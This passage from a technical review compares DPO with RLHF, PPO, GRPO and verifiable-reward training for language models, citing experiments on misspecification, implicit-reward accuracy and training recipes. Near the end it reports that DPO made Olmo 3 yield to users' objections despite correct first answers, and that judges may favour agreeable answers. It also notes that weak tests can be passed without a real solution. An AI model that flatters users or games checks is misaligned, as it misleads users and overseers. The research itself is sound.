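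The tests on language models used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. Training the largest model on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training it on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself raised its accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. IPO and DPO-Positive scored between DPO and AuxDPO in both cases. AuxDPO also did clearly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the smaller models, where misspecification should be most severe.

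These results are encouraging, but they measure multiple-choice accuracy and the ranking of given answers, not the quality of open-ended answers. The tests also did not include classic RLHF, so they cannot show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution in a language model. AuxDPO also needs considerably more memory than DPO. Training the 8-billion-parameter model reserved 81 GiB on the most heavily used processors with AuxDPO, compared with 26 GiB with DPO.

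It is also unclear whether the gains come from correcting misspecification. Non-zero offsets can satisfy the constraint exactly only if the gradients of different answers are linearly dependent. With billions of parameters and a small batch of answers, the gradients will almost always be independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy it exactly. For large models, the implementation therefore tolerates small violations of the constraint and adds a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. These offsets might help for another reason, such as absorbing label noise.

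### When the reward model is the weaker part

The comparison so far has given RLHF an accurate reward model. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption, and the ranking can then reverse.

The three-answer example also shows this if the reward model can express only rewards of the form (*c*, −*c*, 0). From the same skewed comparisons, it learns (1, −1, 0), which ranks the best answer last. The table gives the expected reward under each method, extending the earlier calculation with β at 10 and unlimited labels.

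| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model limited to (*c*, −*c*, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express any distribution** | RLHF 2.067, DPO 2.067 | RLHF 1.968, DPO 2.067 |
| **Policy limited to θ** | RLHF 2.017, DPO 1.968 | RLHF 1.968, DPO 1.968 |

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO by expected reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is limited in what it can represent, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is. If both are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well. If both are limited but one can represent more than the other, either method can do better, depending on whether the separate reward model or DPO's implicit reward is the better estimate of the true reward.

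Fresh samples help in some of these cases. In the three-answer example, a policy near the reference model gives all three answers about equally often, so online DPO would compare the pairs about equally often and reach a θ of about −0.04, close to the RLHF solution. But Shi and colleagues construct another limited-policy case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. When the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. That result assumes that the labels on fresh answers reflect true preferences, so a developer who labels them with the same weak reward model should not expect this advantage.

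They tested the pattern by training GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, to give harmless answers, and used another model's scores as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. With the true reward and a limited policy, RLHF did better than online DPO. With a limited reward model and a full policy, DPO did better. DPO also did better when both were limited, apparently because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

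Shi and colleagues also cite the 2023 film-review experiment as a case where DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak. That explanation is doubtful, because DPO also beat the version of PPO trained on the true reward.

A policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be unable to represent its target. Suppose a two-word answer earns a reward of 1 if it ends in "thanks" and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to detect that word, but a policy must also account for how often the reference model follows each possible first word with "thanks". With β at 1, a first word has a value of 0.62 if "thanks" follows it half the time, and 0.02 if "thanks" follows it 1% of the time. The policy's target therefore depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the reward, and can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

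### How the error shrinks with more data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, relate the two methods' errors to the number of comparisons, *n*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d_R* features and that the log-probabilities of the policy are, up to a constant, a weighted sum of *d_P* features. When both models can represent their targets, the estimation errors grow in proportion to

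$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Both methods have a further error, proportional to β, from staying close to the reference model. For DPO, a smaller β reduces this error but increases the estimation error. Nika and colleagues balance the two by making β proportional to √(*d_P*/*n*), which gives DPO an error of about √(*d_P*/*n*). With 10,000 comparisons, 100 reward features and 400 policy features, and ignoring constants, the errors are 0.1 for RLHF and 0.2 for DPO. Fewer policy features than reward features would favour DPO.

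When no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's additional error is multiplied by β, so Nika and colleagues conclude that developers can control it by lowering β as the amount of data grows. This fits the finding that DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is poor, but lowering β doesn't correct for skewed counts. In the three-answer example with β at 0.1, DPO sets θ to about 10 and nearly always gives answer 1, which earns a reward of 2 even though a reward of 3 was available.

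These bounds apply to simple models, and the number of useful features in a language model is unknown. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data directly by training GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward both reached at least 85% accuracy on the training pairs. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model increasingly outperformed the implicit one on new pairs, whether the labels marked the better answer or the safer one.

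### How well the implicit reward judges new answers

An implicit reward can also fit its training pairs but rank new answers poorly. Lin and colleagues trained implicit rewards and separate reward models on one preference dataset, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, then tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the training dataset's new pairs, the separate reward model was more accurate in only 52% of tests. On the other five datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of tests, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

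The datasets differed in many ways, so the researchers also changed one thing at a time. In one test they changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles, and in another they kept the same prompts but used answers written by a different model. The separate reward model did better in both.

The table gives the average accuracies behind the more mixed results that Razin and colleagues found with six models. Guessing would score 50%.

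| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
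| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH results strongly support the researchers' conclusion about changes in wording, since the implicit reward fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance on a different set of mathematics answers. The chat results are weaker evidence because, although the separate reward model was more accurate on the rewritten answers, the rewriting lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit reward.

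Lin and colleagues tested neither mathematics nor code, so the implicit reward's better result in those areas does not contradict their findings. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

Their clearest evidence on wording comes from a controlled test whose prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected answers were four ways of disagreeing. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases, the separate reward model was still right every time. The implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, so it nearly always ranked disagreement above agreement.

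The explanation given earlier, that a separate reward model scores the whole answer and an implicit reward its particular tokens, follows from how each reward changes in a training step. Let *h* be the vector with which the network represents a whole prompt and answer. If training adjusts only the final layer, one step changes a separate reward model's score for a new answer in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\mathrm{new}},\; h_w - h_l \rangle$$

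The score rises if the new answer's representation is closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. This is usually true of a paraphrase of the chosen answer.

Suppose the implicit reward is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", again by adjusting only the final layer. Each step raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "No" by the same amount and leaves every other logit unchanged. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" therefore keep the same ratio, and the implicit reward ranks neither above the other, however long training runs. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token answers.

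With longer answers, the effect can be counterproductive. Raising a word's probability takes probability from other words that could fill its place, many of which are synonyms, and lowering it gives some probability to those synonyms. A paraphrase of the chosen answer can then lose implicit reward while a paraphrase of the rejected answer gains it, which would explain an accuracy of 2%.

The researchers also tested other explanations. The gap remained when they trained separate reward models on the representations of all the tokens in an answer, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

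An inaccurate implicit reward matters most when developers use it to label new data. The DPO paper had left open whether a policy could improve by labelling its own answers. Lin and colleagues tested this by running two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, labelling fresh answers with either the policy's implicit reward or a separate reward model. Both runs started from the same DPO policy, whose length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. The rate rose to 11.1% with the implicit reward and 13.9% with the separate model.

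### Telling the two faults apart

Developers can look for misspecification by grouping held-out pairs by type, such as subject or source, and comparing the implicit reward's predictions with the labels in each group. In the three-answer example, DPO predicts that 88% of people will choose answer 1 over answer 2, but only 27% do. This error would barely affect overall accuracy because the dataset contains few comparisons of those two answers.

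A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons helps locate the cause. If it ranks the problem pairs correctly and the implicit reward does not, a likely explanation is that the policy cannot represent the reward, although poor generalization could produce the same result. If neither ranks them correctly, the labels may be inconsistent or both models may lack the necessary features.

A more specific test is to do two small training runs on the same kinds of pairs in different proportions, with enough of each kind to learn from. If the policy can represent the true reward, the two runs should lead to similar behaviour. If one run makes a type of answer more common and the other makes it rarer, by more than the usual difference between repeated runs, misspecification is likely. Developers who train only small adapters can also repeat the test with more trainable parameters to see whether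 the gap between the runs shrinks.

To test sensitivity to wording, developers can paraphrase or translate both answers in each held-out pair and measure accuracy again. Razin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to do this. A person should check a sample, because rewriting can remove the quality that made one answer better. Developers can then compare the accuracy on rewritten pairs with that of a separate reward model. In the chat experiment, anyone judging by the size of the drop alone would have picked the wrong model. An implicit reward that fails this test is a poor choice for labelling or filtering new data, but the policy may still write good answers, which developers can check only by sampling them.

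## Testing direct methods against classic RLHF

There is no general theoretical answer to whether DPO or classic RLHF will produce a better model from the same human comparisons, because the result depends on whether the policy or the reward model is weaker. Researchers have therefore trained models both ways, but their findings conflict, partly because they held different factors constant.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

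DPO and PPO should start from the same fine-tuned model and learn from the same labelled pairs. Researchers also need to choose prompts carefully, because PPO can train on prompts without labelled answers and offline DPO cannot. Even with the same labels, PPO uses more compute because it trains extra networks and generates answers throughout training, so researchers should report how much compute each method used. The final judge should have played no part in training. If the reward model that guided PPO also scores the results, PPO gets credit for learning that model's mistakes.

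Equal tuning effort is the easiest condition to break. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it matters. The researchers trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passed its tests. The fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. PPO with a small batch size cut this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, which measure how far each result was above or below the value function's estimate, brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. An iterative version of DPO scored 34.2%, so the winner depended on how well PPO was set up.

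### DPO and PPO on safety, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues also prove that when answers are missing from the data, every policy that exact reward modelling and PPO can produce minimizes the DPO loss, but so do other policies. In their example, which resembles the three-answer one by Song and colleagues, a policy minimizes the DPO loss while giving 90% of its probability to an answer that the reference model never gives.

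The additional solutions exist only because the reference model gives some answer a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. The theorem is therefore consistent with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved, and it does not show that DPO does worse on real models.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both safety and helpfulness. They preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They scored the results using evaluation models that were released with the dataset and not used in training. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

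| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
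| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO's poor first result came largely from the data. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers and removing some pairs raised its safety rate by 40 points. But the preference depended on helpfulness only when both answers in a pair were safe, so removing those pairs made the model less helpful. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was still much less helpful.

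On Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, the gap was smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons with DPO, preferred DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. PPO led iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

The methods differed most on code. On the hardest APPS problems, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.9% to 9.1%, while the rate with iterative DPO was 3.7%. On competition problems from CodeContests, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2%, the PPO model 22.4% and the offline DPO model none. The offline DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments, which suggests that its training collapsed.

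These code results are weak evidence about human preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the tests instead of from a learned reward model. DPO also had awkward pairs to learn from. When none of the model's five sampled programs worked, the researchers used the dataset's solution as the chosen answer. Yan and colleagues found that pairing a dataset solution with the model's own mistake barely helped in mathematics.

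### Data mattered more than the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with DPO and PPO on five datasets. Both methods used the same labelled pairs, up to 60,908 of them, and PPO took its prompts from the same dataset. They averaged scores across 11 benchmarks. The last three columns show how many points PPO gained or lost relative to DPO.

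| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO with all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall, a difference reported as statistically significant. It led consistently in coding. Its average safety lead of 2.3 points came almost entirely from one dataset, and it was less truthful than DPO with four of the five. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain some of their gains.

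The choice of data made a much larger difference. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The fine-tuned model it started from scored 56.8, so some preference data made the model worse. Within UltraFeedback, choosing pairs by the average of the ratings for each quality, instead of by a single overall rating, raised DPO's average from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as switching to PPO gained on average.

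Better reward models helped less than expected. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a five-point gain on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but produced a slightly worse policy. Changing the prompts helped mainly when the goal was narrow. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%, but adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix did not raise the overall average.

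Ivison and colleagues rank data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. They recommend PPO with a large reward model to anyone with the resources to run it, but PPO was riskier in their tests. On a model based on Llama 3, PPO with the larger reward model averaged 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO. Changing the prompt mix cut PPO's score to 58.9, below the fine-tuned model's 61.3.

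### Comparisons with GRPO

Many developers have since replaced PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which needs no value function. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and the algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more probable and the others less probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

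In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with DPO using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied how often they refreshed the policy that generated DPO's training answers: never, every few updates, or at every update. A program checked every answer to the math problems, and one public reward model scored the answers to chat prompts for all the methods. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two chat benchmarks in the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

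| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, fresh answers every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, fresh answers at every update | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Online DPO, which trains on freshly generated answers, performed about as well as GRPO. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher when GPT-4o was the judge, and online DPO scored higher when the judge was an older version of GPT-4. Offline DPO did clearly worse on every test. On mathematics, online DPO scored 58.9% when new answers were generated only every 100 updates, as good as when they were generated at every update. The longer interval lets developers generate many answers in parallel.

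This experiment separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of a preference model, which other studies mix together. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of iterative DPO's lead to the separate preference model that labels the new answers. The mathematics runs used no preference model, and the offline answers came from the starting model itself, so fresh samples probably caused the five-point gap.

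The result still seems to conflict with two others. Swamy and colleagues found that offline DPO did about as well as online DPO when the starting model wrote the answers. But their task was summarization, and the chat runs here lasted up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes. That gave the policy much more time to move away from its original answers. Xu and colleagues found that iterative DPO made a coding model worse even with reliable labels. They inserted dataset solutions when the model had no correct answer, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts and refreshed the answers more often. Nobody has tested whether these differences explain the conflict.

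Fresh samples also caused problems. *Humanline* (2025) summarizes the general finding that online methods perform better but cost more and are less stable. Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO runs suddenly diverge. On mathematics, the variety of next-token choices fell sharply under every method that used fresh samples, and with a fixed reference model, answers sometimes became far too short. On chat, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The study covers only one starting model, so it cannot show how either method scales.

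### Rewards that a program can check

The mathematics runs use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with a reference answer, treating 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests, and for instructions, it can check constraints such as a word limit. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, a rule gave a reward of −1 to any malformed audio setting, which helps explain why GRPO preserved the format even without a KL penalty.

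Such a check avoids several problems with ratings. It gives the same result every time, does not reward flattery for its own sake, and works on answers unlike any that people have labelled. It also takes little effort to repeat, so developers can keep checking new answers throughout training. These checks don't require reinforcement learning, since DPO can use them to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

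Automatic checks have gaps even in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues left out proofs, which cannot be verified by matching answers; multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without sound reasoning; and synthetic problems, whose reference answers might be wrong. A lucky guess can pass a check on the final answer, and a program can pass a weak set of tests without solving the problem.

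Many tasks have no such check. Two good pieces of advice to a grieving friend may have nothing in common, and neither can be checked against a reference answer. For these tasks, developers must go back to human raters, a reward model or a language model acting as judge, which brings back the problems with ratings.

In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, training on tasks with checkable answers improved chat performance less than training on chat did. Online DPO on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 34.9, compared with 50.4 for chat alone. But training on chat alone lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Combining both kinds of prompt in one run raised both scores, to 57.3% on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

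The order mattered when a model was trained on chat and mathematics in separate stages. Training on chat first gave 54.7% on MATH500 and 62.3 on Arena-Hard. Training on mathematics first gave a similar Arena-Hard score of 61.2 but only 33.3% on MATH500, so the chat stage had erased everything the model gained from the mathematics stage.

### Where developers now put DPO

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use DPO between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, as Blank and colleagues describe. *Olmo 3* reports gains at each stage for its reasoning models. Its developers argue that contrasting good and bad answers takes the model further than imitation can and prepares it for reinforcement learning. They also used DPO to teach the version that answers without a long reasoning trace to be concise, and it stayed concise through RLVR.

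Other developers cite cost and safety as reasons for the same order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends supervised fine-tuning first, because reinforcement learning has nothing to grade until the model can produce valid attempts. DPO comes next, to establish manners and safety before a strong task reward can erode them. Reinforcement learning comes last because it is the most expensive and fragile stage. *Thomson* (2026) describes DPO as a much cheaper way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and uses it in place of a separate supervised stage. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger one's token probabilities, followed by a single pass of offline DPO.

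DPO can also be the last stage of training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they ran it after RLVR, with a Qwen model as the judge. Average scores on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Online DPO alone was enough for the smaller model but made the larger one's answers short and brittle, so they gave the larger one a round of offline DPO first.

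Mathematics scores rose by more than four points at both model sizes, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues saw a sharp fall when chat training came second. The likely reason is that the Apertus preference data included mathematics, code and reasoning prompts, while the chat data in the earlier experiment consisted of ordinary requests to ChatGPT.

Several 2026 training recipes list no DPO stage, including those in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). All three use on-policy distillation, in which specialist models guide a single model on answers it wrote itself.

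| Recipe | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| *Thomson* | General DPO, DPO for research tasks, reinforcement learning |
| *Limite 1B* | Distillation, DPO, alternating reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning |
| *Apertus 1.5* | Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, DPO, then training on a written charter (smaller model only) |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning by subject, on-policy distillation, RLHF, further reinforcement learning |
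| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, twelve specialists, on-policy distillation |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two experts, each with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation |

These recipes show what developers find practical, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. A gain from DPO does not show that reinforcement learning with the same compute would have gained less. DPO can also reduce accuracy. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that initially became less accurate after DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network, and a mechanism for balancing load among the experts had changed the top choice of expert for 54% of tokens. With that mechanism off, the figure fell to 5% and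 DPO preserved the model's reasoning.

### What benchmark wins leave out

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure which answers a language model judge prefers. Even a judge that took no part in training can share the human raters' biases. If both favour confident or agreeable answers, a method that learns this bias more thoroughly will win more often.

Ivison and colleagues' Chatbot Arena runs show that a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. Training with DPO on the 2023 data raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8 but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. The researchers suggest that the site's volunteers preferred more toxic answers. PPO used the same ratings and also lowered safety, but only to 79.4. In a separate test, longer training kept improving AlpacaEval results while scores on mathematics and precise instruction-following fell.

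Asking a judge model to rate honesty directly may not help much. For the offline Apertus data, a Qwen model scored truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately. The four scores were so closely correlated that the developers saved time by using helpfulness alone for online DPO. The honesty score therefore added little information beyond the helpfulness score.

Factual benchmarks have a different limitation: they test whether a model knows the answer, but not whether it keeps to that answer when a user objects. In the tests by Blank and colleagues, DPO made Olmo 3 much more likely to give in when challenged, although its first answers were all correct both before and after DPO. To compare methods on honesty, developers need tests like these, in which the answer that pleases the user is known to be false.
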